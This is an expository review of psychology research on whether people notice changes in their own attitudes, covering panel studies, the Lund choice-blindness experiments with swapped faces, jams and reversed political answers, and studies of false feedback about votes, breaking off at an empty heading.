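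The ceiling could be lower still, since agreement between items on one questionnaire does not measure how much a person's answers vary from day to day. Driebe and colleagues also specified a long-term partner in 2019 but not in 2006, so some of the measured change may reflect the new wording. People therefore probably know more about how their preferences have changed than .20 suggests, but correcting for this much noise would still not show good self-knowledge.

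### Wishes about medical treatment

Mistakes about one's earlier preferences for medical care can have practical consequences. *From Primary to Presidency* cites two studies, by Gready and colleagues (2000) and Sharman and colleagues (2008), in which people said how they would want doctors to treat them in difficult health scenarios. Many changed their preferences over the years, and most believed they had always held their current ones.

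A person who doesn't notice that her wishes about medical treatment have changed has little reason to revise a written statement of them. If she asked for every available treatment at 60 and would refuse most of them at 70, she may assume that the document already reflects her current wishes. She can't rely on her memory of the earlier decision to catch the mistake, but she would find it by rereading the document.

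As with the voters, some of these changes may be noise. Few healthy people have a firm view on whether they would want a feeding tube, and their answers could vary with how they picture the scenario. Whether a change is real or noise may not matter much to a doctor, because either way the document and the patient's present answer disagree and the patient does not know it.

### Personality, and what other people see

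In *Do people know how their personality has changed?*, Robins and colleagues (2005) followed 290 students through four years of college. At the beginning and end, the students completed the same questionnaires on five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. They then rated how much they had changed on each trait. Most thought they had changed substantially, and their ratings corresponded somewhat to the measured changes.

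Middle-aged people were less likely than students to think they had changed. *Self-Perceptions of Stability and Change in Personality at Midlife* followed 2,242 people for six to nine years and asked how their personality had changed over a six-year period. About 53% said they had stayed the same, 39% that they had changed a little, and 9% that they had changed a good deal. Students may have changed more, since most are leaving home and taking on adult responsibilities, or they may report more change because they expect it.

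A friend or relative might be a better judge, and researchers often rely on relatives when they study patients whose illness may affect their self-knowledge. This assumes that people and their relatives would normally agree. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, tested the assumption in healthy students. The study began with 259 students, and 150 remained by the fourth and last round of questionnaires, a year and a half later. In each round, the students rated their own personalities, and people they had nominated, mostly friends and family members who knew them well, rated the students too.

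Students and informants both described the student as he or she was at the time, and the researchers calculated the changes from these ratings, so nobody had to remember what the student used to be like. The researchers found no correlation between changes in the students' ratings of themselves and changes in the informants' ratings. A student who came to describe herself as more outgoing was no more likely than other students to have a friend who also came to rate her as more outgoing.

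This does not show that either side was wrong, because the change scores contain a lot of noise. Personality changes little in 18 months, so the two ratings correlate highly. If each rating had a reliability of .9 and the two correlated at .8, for instance, the change scores would have a reliability of only .5. A true agreement of .3 would then appear as .15, which is too small to pass the strict significance threshold that Nguyen and colleagues adopted. In a sample of 150, that threshold requires a simple correlation of about .21.

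A study of 1,630 older adults, with intervals of about six and a half years, found strong agreement between self-reports and informants' reports over time. But a person and an informant can agree at every interview that the person is outgoing and still disagree about whether he has become more so. Informants' reports are useful for checking large changes, but the evidence does not show that they are reliable enough to settle a disagreement about modest changes in healthy people.

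### Changes that did not happen

In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross found that people remembered an improvement that had not taken place. Students who had signed up for a study-skills course rated their skills, and the researchers then assigned some to take the course and others to a waiting list. Afterwards, those who had taken the course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not improve the students' grades, but they could believe it had worked by lowering their estimate of their original skills.

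The course members remembered changing more than they had, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the students who read about spanking. This fits the idea that people judge whether they have changed by how likely change seems, since someone who has just spent weeks trying to improve will expect progress.

Markus's panel contains a milder case. According to Lowenthal and Loewenstein, the parents believed that their political views had changed more than their children believed theirs had, although there was no significant difference between the generations. The parents may have believed, as many do, that people grow more conservative with age, and concluded that they had too.

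Some people also reported changes that their ratings did not show. In the Pennsylvania interviews, between 11% and 29% of the voters whose ratings had hardly moved said that their views had changed. In Berlin, participants tended to say that a partner's intelligence had become more important to them, although their average rating of its importance was almost the same as 13 years before. The ratings in both studies are noisy, so some of these people may have noticed a real change that the questionnaires missed. The study-skills experiment is more convincing because it had a comparison group of students on the waiting list.

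### Basic values

No panel study seems to have measured people's basic values, asked them years later how those values had changed, and compared the answers. The evidence on values is therefore indirect.

Driebe and colleagues' study comes closest, because an ideal is a standard that a person applies to many possible partners, though it covers only one part of life, unlike a value such as honesty. People's standards also kept much of their order. The correlation between a person's two profiles, which measures how far the same preferences stayed near the top and bottom of the list, was .73. It falls to .53 after removing the preferences nearly everyone shares, such as ranking warmth above wealth.

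If basic values are at least this stable, it would be hard to study how well people notice changes in them. Few people's values would change much over several years, so much of the measured change would be noise, and most people who said their values were the same would be right. A researcher would need a large sample and repeated measurements to find out whether the few whose values had changed would also say they were the same.

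## Do people notice when they are handed a choice they did not make?

Panel researchers may wait years for people to change, and they cannot always tell a real change from a noisy rating. Cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden avoid both problems by leaving a person's preference alone and secretly altering the record of it. They ask someone to choose between two options, hand over the rejected one, and ask why the person chose it. They call the failure to notice the swap choice blindness.

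### Three swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, the participant picked up the photograph and explained the choice.

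In three of those six cases, the experimenter used a card trick. A copy of the other face was hidden behind each photograph, and he slid that copy across while his sleeve covered the photograph the participant had pointed to. The participant could not see the face for about two seconds.

The researchers excluded two people because a clumsy performance gave the trick away, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Any sign of noticing counted, such as a remark that something had gone wrong with the choice.

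Participants reported more detections in an interview afterwards. The researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. They counted a correct pick even if the person also picked unswapped ones. On this generous count, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. If the interview had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, it would have added only one detection.

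People noticed the swap more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, report a total detection rate of 36% for these people, against 20% for people who had two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to detection, although independent raters had judged one set of pairs much less alike than the other.

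Some of these detections happened only because the person had caught an earlier swap, become suspicious and examined every later photograph. The researchers therefore also calculated the detection rate without the trials that followed a person's first detection. According to Petitmengin and colleagues, this lowers the total rate to 20.4% and the rate at the time of the swap to 8.2%.

This correction may go too far, because it removes the most observant people from the later trials along with the effect of suspicion. If two observant people in a group of ten catch all three of their swaps and the other eight catch none, the detection rate is 6 of 30, or 20%. Discarding the trials after each person's first detection lowers it to 2 of 26, or 8%. The rate for unsuspecting people probably lies somewhere between the corrected and uncorrected rates.

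The share of swaps detected can also be lower than the share of people who notice at least one. In an earlier version on a computer, 22 people faced five swaps each and detected 32% of them, but 13 people caught at least one.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson and colleagues recorded what people said about the faces and gave the transcripts to raters who did not know which reasons followed a swap. Some reasons could only be about the face the person had been handed in the swap. In the researchers' example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, because dark hair cannot have been his reason for choosing her.

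Other reasons could only be about the face the participant had chosen. For example, a man holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. He remembered something about his choice but did not notice that he was holding the wrong photograph. The researchers put a reason in either category only if all the raters agreed. Many reasons, such as "a nice face", were general enough to fit both faces.

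The raters also scored each reason from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. Reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ on any of these. The average scores were near the middle of the scale, so this was not because everyone was too bored to say much. The two kinds of reason also did not differ in length, in laughter, or in how often people could give no reason. After a swap, people were more likely to question their own motives, but they did so in only 5% of cases.

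The raters might have missed subtle differences, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues analysed the wording by computer in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006). They ran the experiment with another 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. They compared 163 reasons given for swapped faces with 228 given for real choices. In one condition, the experimenter encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute, which gave any difference more chance to show.

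The longer explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the short explanations or in the transcripts from 2005. The researchers made 47 comparisons on the new transcripts, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of them would be significant by chance.

A listener therefore learns almost nothing from such an explanation about whether the speaker made the choice. This doesn't show that people also invent their reasons for real choices. True and false reasons could easily sound alike, because someone describing a face will mention the eyes, hair and smile whether or not they influenced the choice. The Lund researchers still regard confabulation in ordinary reasons as a hypothesis to be tested.

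### Do people notice more when the choice matters?

In a commentary published with Johansson and colleagues' 2006 paper, the psychologists Moore and Haggard objected that the choice was unimportant, since few people care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive. They argued that with so little at stake, a participant handed the wrong photograph would find it easier to make up a reason for choosing it than to accept that her action had failed. They suggested testing decisions on moral issues instead.

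The Lund researchers replied that people often make judgements about attractiveness and that many have strong opinions about it. They also pointed to a study they were running outside the laboratory, published as *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010). The researchers posed as consultants checking the quality of a supermarket's jam and tea. They asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas, choose a favourite of each, sample it again and explain the choice. For either the jam or the tea, the jars had a lid at each end and a different product in each half, and the researchers secretly turned them over before the last sample.

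Shoppers detected 33.3% of the jam swaps and 32.2% of the tea swaps. In more than a third of these detections, the shopper said the sample was somehow different this time, perhaps stronger or sweeter, but did not realise it was the other product. Without these cases, the rate is about 21%. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps.

The researchers promised half of the shoppers their chosen product as a gift, expecting this to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference to how often shoppers detected swaps of jam. For tea, those who expected the gift detected 19.6% of the swaps, compared with 46.3% for the others.

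Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran the kind of test Moore and Haggard had asked for. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and half rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

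Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings. Two of the three now had the opposite meaning, because a slip of paper with the original wording had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing a reversed version underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should.

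Participants corrected 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed issues. Nearly all who noticed a reversal assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. About 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once.

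Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried the method on voters during the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). People marked on a line from 0 to 100% how much they agreed with each of 12 policies that divided the left from the right, such as raising petrol taxes. Meanwhile the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original.

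The researchers altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 voters and asked them to justify about four of these. The voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to justify, and 47% of the voters corrected none. Those who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no more likely to make a correction.

| What the researchers altered | Noticed at the time | Noticed by any measure |
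|---|---|---|
| Choice of face (2005) | 13% | 26% |
| Choice of jam | 14% | 33% |
| Choice of tea | 14% | 32% |
| Answer on a moral principle | 34% | 44% |
| Answer on a current moral issue | 49% | 50% |
| Answer on an election issue | 22% | not given |

People are not worse at noticing changes when the subject is more important, but they are not consistently better either. They noticed more reversed moral opinions than swapped faces or jams, yet voters close to an election missed most of the altered answers.

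The procedures differ too much for the table to isolate the effect of importance. The moral reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, or 55% of the scale's length, while the alterations to the voters' answers averaged 36%. However, the size of the alteration did not predict which answers the voters corrected. A mark on an unnumbered line may also be harder to remember than a numbered rating such as 9.

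Comparisons within each study are more informative. The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a moral statement, the more often they noticed its reversal. But they still missed 31.4% of the reversals when their answer had been a 1 or a 9, the ends of the scale. Reversing a 9 changes the answer far more than reversing a 6, so it is unclear how much the strength of the opinion helped. Politically active people noticed more reversals of statements about current issues than of abstract principles. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than others.

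People therefore seem somewhat more likely to notice a switch when they care about the particular question, but not when they think of themselves as people of conviction. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) also reports no effect for choices with more personal relevance. Choice blindness must still have limits. The Lund researchers accept that anyone who married one person and went home with a stranger would notice.

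### Were the participants being polite?

Moore and Haggard also suspected that some participants noticed a mismatch but did not want to tell the experimenter. This is a reasonable worry, because telling a researcher that he has handed over the wrong photograph can be awkward.

The Lund researchers doubted that participants had noticed the swaps and kept quiet, because many were astonished to learn about the trick. In the 2005 experiment, they described a study with swapped faces to people who had shown no sign of suspicion, and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. Anyone who had noticed and kept quiet could easily have admitted it at that point.

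Admitting to noticing a mismatch was even easier in the survey on moral opinions, since anyone can misread a statement or tick the wrong box. In the jam, tea and moral studies, the researchers also explained the trick before asking a final time whether participants had noticed it. Participants who felt foolish had a reason to say they had, and false claims would make the detection rates too high.

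In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), Vogel, Hall and colleagues had 80 people choose between faces on a computer and then select the feature that had mattered most. Next to the features was a button marked "I actually prefer the other face", which let participants reject a face without contradicting anyone. They pressed it in only 1.6% of trials without any manipulation, so they weren't changing their minds at random. When the computer had swapped the faces, they still accepted the wrong one 77% of the time. Vogel and colleagues also cite several studies in which people's concern with making a good impression was unrelated to choice blindness.

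### Weak preferences and lost memories

A shopper who likes two jams almost equally loses little by getting the wrong one and may not bother to check. Consistent with this, shoppers who noticed a jam swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed it, although this was not true for tea.

Hall and colleagues also considered whether the shoppers could not tell the samples apart. Shoppers said telling them apart was easy, with average ratings of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea, and those who had missed a swap gave similar ratings to those who had not faced one. But people can be wrong about this, as were the 84% who believed they would notice a swapped face. A better test would have been to give the shoppers an unlabelled spoonful and ask which of the two jams it was.

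A similar objection to the moral survey is that people had no real opinion to reverse. Hall and colleagues resist this because it would imply that about half of Swedes have no settled view on the most prominent current moral issues. But that could be at least partly true, since people often change their answers when they are asked the same questions again in panel surveys.

A participant may also have had a clear preference but forgotten what she chose. Her failure to notice the swap would then be evidence about her memory of the option, not about how well she knows her own tastes. In a preliminary study, Johansson and colleagues tracked the eyes of 18 people and found that they looked at the photographs both before and after choosing, yet still missed most of the swaps. But people can look at a face without remembering it, and nobody asked these participants to pick out the original afterwards.

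*Refining our understanding of choice* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, suggests that memory may explain why some people give false reasons and others do not. On this view, someone who remembers the important features of what she chose does not need to make up a reason. The man who said that a solemn woman had smiled does not fit this view well, because he remembered a feature of his original choice but still did not notice the swap.

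### Asking people to relive the choice

Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether people could remember more about their choice with help. They repeated the experiment with the photographs from the 2006 study, let participants look for as long as they liked, and swapped three faces for each person. For two of the swaps they asked the usual question, and participants noticed about as few of these swaps as participants in Lund had. For the other swap they gave each participant a guided interview, and 80% of these swaps were detected.

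The interviewer brought the participant back to the moment of the choice by asking what she had seen, heard and felt. If she began to justify her choice or talk about her general tastes, he led her back to that moment. He took slower speech and an unfocused gaze as signs that she was reliving the moment rather than making up an explanation.

The high detection rate is strong evidence that most people still had some memory of the face they chose when they picked up the photograph. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader claim that, with guidance, people can become aware of how they make decisions. To notice a swap, a person needs to remember which face she chose, but she doesn't need to know why.

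The guided interview also differed from the usual question in its timing. The experimenter handed the photograph back face down and began the interview before the participant had seen it. Participants could therefore recall the face they had chosen without the wrong one in front of them, and they spent longer thinking about it. To test whether the guidance itself helped, researchers would need another group who described their chosen face unaided for the same length of time, also with the photograph face down.

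### Noticing without saying so

A person who does not clearly detect a change might still sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. The shoppers who found their second sample sweeter or stronger may be an example. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) reports another possible sign from Argentina, where participants were less confident in altered political answers than in their real ones, even when they had not detected the alteration.

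In the supermarket study, by contrast, shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those who received what they chose. They also found the samples about as easy to tell apart, although for tea the difference between the groups only just missed statistical significance. The two studies used different materials and measures, so both results could be right.

If the Argentine result holds, an experimenter who compares many answers might find signs of an alteration that the person has not reported. This would be of little use to the person, who would at most feel slightly less sure of an answer and could feel that way for many other reasons.

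### Other laboratories and newer experiments

Much of the evidence comes from a research group at Lund University. The group's overview, *Choice Blindness*, lists further demonstrations with recorded voices, monetary gambles and a mock online shop, several of which were unpublished at the time. It also mentions other researchers' work on objects that people chose by touch.

Independent groups have also found the effect. The French experiment reproduced the low detection rate under the usual questioning, and the Argentine one used political statements online and in person. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), researchers in Singapore, describe the effect as replicated across a variety of domains. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) used the method with Democrats and Republicans. The existence of choice blindness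 is therefore well supported, although the detection rate depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count as detection.

In a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Vogel reports that people continued to miss false feedback about their choices even after they were told to look for it. A lack of suspicion therefore cannot fully explain the effect. The finding also casts doubt on the view of the Lund researchers in 2005, who had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps immediately if they knew to look for them.

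The 2024 experiment also showed that people can reject a choice they did make. In some trials, the computer forced the cursor away from the face the participant was aiming for. If the cursor landed on the unwanted face and the computer showed that face, participants accepted it only 27% of the time. If the computer instead swapped the faces, so that participants got the one they had wanted, they rejected it 59% of the time and were very confident that they preferred the other.

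Vogel and colleagues suggest that people may use a shortcut, reasoning that if the cursor goes to the wrong place, the face there cannot be the one they chose. When the cursor moved normally, the same shortcut would have led them to accept a face they had not chosen.

A rejection was much stronger evidence of a swap when the cursor moved normally than when it was diverted. With a normal cursor, people rejected 23% of the faces they had not chosen and 1.6% of those they had, so a rejection raised the odds of a swap by a factor of about 14. With a diverted cursor, they rejected 73% and 59%, so a rejection raised the odds by a factor of only 1.2. They caught far more of the swaps with the diverted cursor, but mostly because they were more willing to reject any face.

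### A false record is not a changed mind

In a choice-blindness experiment, the experimenter falsifies the record of the participant's preference, and she fails to notice that the record does not match her choice. Her preference has not changed at the moment of the swap, unlike the attitudes in the persuasion experiments. Accepting the false record may later change her preference, but that is a separate effect.

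The detection rates in these experiments therefore do not measure how often people miss a change in their own attitudes. Someone who accepts the wrong face has not missed a change in her taste, because her taste did not change. A person could be good at spotting false records and still not notice that her opinions had drifted over ten years, or the reverse.

The experiments bear on how people should use records to check whether they have changed. Someone who rereads an old statement of her wishes about medical treatment will discover a change only if she notices that she no longer agrees with it. The people in the park missed about half of the reversed statements, only minutes after rating the originals, and many argued for the reversed versions. She would probably pay more attention to a decision about her own treatment, but she might still see her signature, assume that the document expressed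 her current wishes, and think of good reasons to support it. It would be safer for her to write down what she wants now before she looks at the old version.

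## Can a false report of a person's choice change what they want later?

Researchers test whether accepting a false record changes a participant's later preference by leaving them with the record and then asking the same question again without trickery.

In older experiments on whether choices change preferences, people rated a set of paintings, chose between two they had rated about equally, and rated them all again. Ratings usually rose for the chosen painting and fell for the rejected one. In 2010, Chen and Risen found the same pattern when people gave both ratings before choosing, so the choice could not have caused it. A single rating is noisy, and the choice gives extra information about which painting the person liked better all along. Swaps avoid this problem because whether a participant receives the option she chose or the other one is random.

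### Choosing again between the same faces

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of faces and swapped three of their choices. Participants explained each of these choices and rated both faces. They then chose again from all 15 pairs, with no swaps, and rated the faces one at a time.

Participants chose the face they had first chosen 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap. When they had not detected the swap, they chose it again 44% of the time, so in most of these cases they switched to the face they had first turned down.

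The 44% probably exaggerates the effect. Someone who barely prefers one face is more likely both to miss the swap and to choose differently the second time anyway. The drop from 93% to 57% is better evidence because it includes the swaps that people detected.

The final ratings also changed. Without a swap, people rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points above the other on a ten-point scale. After a swap, the gap was 0.2 points, mostly because they now gave the rejected face a higher rating.

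A second experiment tested whether people came to like the rejected face because they had looked at it for longer. In it, 20 people went through the swaps without rating the faces, while another 20 held a photo of either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, with no deception. The share of repeated choices fell from 83% to 62% after a swap, and from 88% to 78% after people had held the rejected face. Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot explain the effect. Exposure probably isn't the whole explanation, but each percentage comes from only 60 choices, and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

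### Political opinions a week later

The experiments with faces measured everything in one session, but Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, measured attitudes again a week later. They tested 140 people on the Lund University campus, then repeated the experiment with another 232. Each person used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 policies on a line from 0 to 100. One policy was to transfer control of schools from local councils to the state.

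The experimenter then went through four of the answers with the participant. The tablet had moved two of the marks across the midpoint, so that support looked like opposition or the reverse. Half the participants only read each statement aloud and described their answer. The others also had to explain why they held that view. Participants could press a button to correct any mark, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

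They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week, and did not learn about the trick until the end. This table shows how far people moved towards the false answers they had accepted. The figures are calculated from the combined estimates for both experiments.

| What participants did with the false answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
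| Only read it out | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also gave reasons for it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

Answers that the tablet had not altered hardly changed. When participants accepted a false answer, the answer they gave a week later was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original 41% of the time in the first experiment and 47% in the second.

These percentages have the same weakness as the 44% for faces, because people tended to accept false answers on questions where they felt less confident. A fairer comparison includes the altered answers that people corrected, since the tablet randomly selected which answers to alter. After a week, about 26% of all altered answers in the first experiment and 27% in the second had changed sides, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered answers. The alterations therefore moved about one extra answer in seven across the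 midpoint in the first experiment, and one in ten in the second.

The effect of giving reasons is also less certain than it appears in the table. People who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the alterations, but the difference was not significant after allowing for confidence and strength of opinion. Those who still accepted a false answer may therefore have held weaker opinions than those who accepted one without having to explain it. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, having to give reasons added only about 3 points to the shift measured minutes later, and this increase was not significant in either experiment.

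### Invented votes

Choice-blindness experiments falsify an answer that the person really gave. In *The Cognitive Impact of Past Behavior* (2000), Albarracin and Wyer instead made up the answers. They told students that a computer could measure their unconscious views on university policies. Statements flashed on the screen too briefly to read, and the students pressed "yes" or "no" by intuition. The computer then told them how they had "voted" on each policy.

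One policy would require every student to take comprehensive exams before graduating. The students had seen no statement about introducing these exams, but the computer told half of them that they had voted for the exams and the other half that they had voted against.

The first experiment used 36 students with neutral opinions. Those told they had voted for the exams gave the idea of supporting them an average rating of 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 3.7 for the others. When the researchers asked both groups to vote, 72% of the first and 11% of the second supported the exams. In another experiment, 96 students voted in a ballot that appeared to be secret, and the figures were 45% and 9%. The apparent secrecy makes it less likely that the students were only trying to look consistent to the researchers.

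Albarracín and McNatt (2005), in *Maintenance and Decay of Past Behavior Influences*, gave 109 students similar feedback and measured their attitudes immediately, after one week and after two weeks. At each session, half also answered questions about possible good and bad effects of the exams, such as higher salaries for graduates and more stress for students.

| Feedback and later questions | Attitude immediately | Attitude after two weeks |
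|---|---|---|
| "Voted for", no questions about results | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| "Voted against", no questions about results | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| "Voted for", questions about results | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| "Voted against", questions about results | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Higher numbers on this ten-point scale mean a more favourable attitude. Students who received no feedback averaged 4.4 at first and 4.3 two weeks later.

The effect lasted at least two weeks among students who were not asked about the exams' advantages and disadvantages. It had almost disappeared among those who had to consider both, because the students who thought they had voted for the exams became less favourable towards them. Albarracín and McNatt argue that these students brought their attitudes into line with what they now believed about the exams. They acknowledge that the questions may have made students feel free to express an opposition they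 had felt all along.

In a final vote, the students who had not answered the extra questions still followed the feedback. Of those told they had voted for the exams, 38% supported them, compared with 4% of the others. Among students who had answered the questions, the pattern reversed, with support at 8% among those told they had voted for the exams and 44% among the others. The average attitudes of these two groups had moved closer but had not reversed, and each group had only about two dozen students, so the reversal in votes needs replication.

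Thinking about a false answer can therefore strengthen or weaken its effect, depending on what people think about. The Lund participants had to defend one side, while the students had to consider both. In another experiment by Albarracín and McNatt, 52 people chose a pen to keep and then listed its good points, its bad points or both. Those who listed only good points were happiest with their choice. But every participant listed something, so the result does not show whether listing good points increased satisfaction or listing bad points reduced it.

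### Inference, persuasion or memory?

Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 75 out of 100, and the tablet later shows her answer as 25. She may infer from the mark that she opposes the policy. She may also persuade herself to oppose it while giving reasons for the false answer. Or she may remember 25 as her first answer and repeat it when asked again, perhaps without having changed her view.

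Every participant in the experiment with faces explained the choice, so the results cannot separate inference from persuasion. The political experiment partly separates them, because people who only read out the false answer also shifted, without arguing for it aloud. They might still have thought of reasons silently.

Albarracin and Wyer tested whether the feedback worked by making students silently think of reasons. They played some students a loud recorded conversation while they answered the questions. If reasoning were the only cause, this distraction should have removed most of the feedback's effect. It reduced the effect somewhat, but not quite significantly. In the later study by Albarracín and McNatt, the students' beliefs about the exams' results accounted for only about a fifth of the relationship between the feedback and their attitudes. Both findings suggest that reasoning contributes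 to the shift but does not explain all of it.

Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, gives more weight to the false reasons and describes them as important in producing the change. However, in the second political experiment, participants who accepted a false answer and defended it for longer did not shift further than those who spoke briefly. Among those who corrected the false answer, the ones who took longer did move slightly towards it. The researchers had the impression that some had started to defend it before they realised it was wrong.

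A false report can change people's attitudes even when they have no earlier answer to misremember. The students had never voted on the exams, yet their attitudes changed after they received false reports of their votes.

Memory may still have played a part in the political experiment. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants had both a trace of their original answer and a memory of the false one, and settled between the two. After a few minutes, answers had shifted on average about half the distance from the original to the false one, which fits this idea. But the average would be the same if half the participants had repeated the false answer and the other half had returned to their original one.

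In a clearer test, researchers would tell some participants about the alteration before measuring their attitudes again. Participants who had only inferred their view from the false answer would then have no reason to keep it, while those who had found convincing reasons for it still would. The researchers could also ask participants to recall their first answer, to see whether only those who misremembered it had shifted. The Lund group did not reveal the alterations until after the final measurements, so its experiments can't be used to compare participants who knew about the alteration with those who didn't.

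### How lasting and how general is the effect?

The political shift shrank by a third to a half within a week. The study ended there, so it is unknown whether the shift later levelled off or disappeared. Strandberg and colleagues report that Taya and colleagues found swapped faces changed people's preferences in the short term but not a week later. People may find it easier to remember a position on schools than a preference between two strangers.

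Some evidence suggests a much longer effect. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed by too quickly to see, but only meaningless symbols had appeared. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, and Johansson and colleagues report that some of this change remained up to three years later. Because the destinations in each pair had started with equal ratings, the result does not show that false feedback can reverse a clear preference for that long.

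In the political experiments, people were more likely to correct a false answer when their original answer was extreme and when they were confident in it. People who did well on a short test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong also corrected more false answers. But once people had accepted a false answer, neither their earlier confidence nor their test score clearly affected how far their opinions shifted.

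Two-thirds of the 96 students in Albarracin and Wyer's experiment had previously said they strongly supported or strongly opposed the exams. The invented vote did not affect these students significantly less than neutral ones. But a strong opinion about university exams differs from a conviction that has guided someone's life. Strandberg and colleagues leave open whether false feedback about people's values could make them more altruistic, fair or patriotic.

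The second political experiment reproduced the main result of the first, but the same laboratory ran both, using the same statements and mostly young adults. Results on voting are mixed. In the Swedish election study, Hall and colleagues summarised each person's altered answers as a political score, then asked again how they intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports no change in voting intentions in Argentina, contrary to the result in Sweden. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". None of these results directly contradicts the shift on particular policies, because someone can change her mind about schools and still vote for the same party.

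### Showing people their own answers

A record can change the attitude it describes. If the woman who supported a policy at 75 accepted a false mark at 25 and gave reasons for it, the average shift would put her at about 55 a week later. Her new answer would be sincere, but closer to the false record than her original answer was. A researcher who showed people a record and later asked for their views would therefore find more agreement with it than at the start.

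Johansson and colleagues go further and suggest that measuring any preference might change it. There was little sign of this in the political experiments, where people who saw their real answers gave almost the same ones later. But those people saw their answers within minutes of giving them, before their views had time to change. If someone's views have changed over the years, an accurate record of her old position could have more effect, by drawing her back towards it. This may be why the students in the television-violence experiment who first heard their old rating reported less change than the others.

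## Why do people miss changes in themselves?

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several explanations for why people fail to notice that they have changed. Some began as accounts of why attitudes change, while others concern memory or the way people answer questions about themselves, so more than one could be right. They lead to different predictions about who will make the mistake, in which direction, and whether showing people what they used to think would help.

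### Learning one's attitudes from one's behaviour

Daryl Bem, who ran the essay experiment with McConnell, argued that people often learn their own attitudes as they learn other people's, by observing what they do. Someone who isn't sure how much she cares about politics may judge by how often she reads about it. Bem called this self-perception and thought that people rely on it when their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. A student who has no strong feelings about the curriculum and has just written an essay against student control of it will conclude that she opposes student control. If someone then asks what she thought last week, she has the same evidence and gives the same answer.

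The invented votes support this account, because students came to favour exams after a computer told them they had voted for exams. An experiment by Wood suggests when people are most likely to reason this way. She gave students a short time to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and what they had done to preserve it. A week or two later, she asked some of them to present arguments for preservation to people on campus, and offered half of them $5.

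Among students who had listed little, those offered money were less likely to attribute their agreement to their own beliefs, and they rated preservation less favourably than the unpaid students did. Students who had listed more remained relatively favourable whether or not they were offered money, apparently because they had enough to draw on without interpreting their own behaviour.

Self-perception is a less convincing explanation for the students who read about spanking. The researchers chose the text for them, so they had done nothing that implied a new belief, yet they missed most of the change in their own attitudes.

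### Avoiding a conflict with the past

Cognitive dissonance theory explains the same mistake differently. A student who has argued against her own view feels uncomfortable, and she relieves the discomfort by adopting the view she argued for. Remembering her old opinion clearly would bring the conflict back, so she has a motive to forget it.

The best support for this explanation comes from the tuition experiment, in which choosing to write the essay seemed to distort people's memory, but the later replication casts doubt on the effect of choice. The explanation also requires that people have something to lose by remembering, yet they make the same mistake about matters as trivial as sweets.

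### Reminding people of their old attitude

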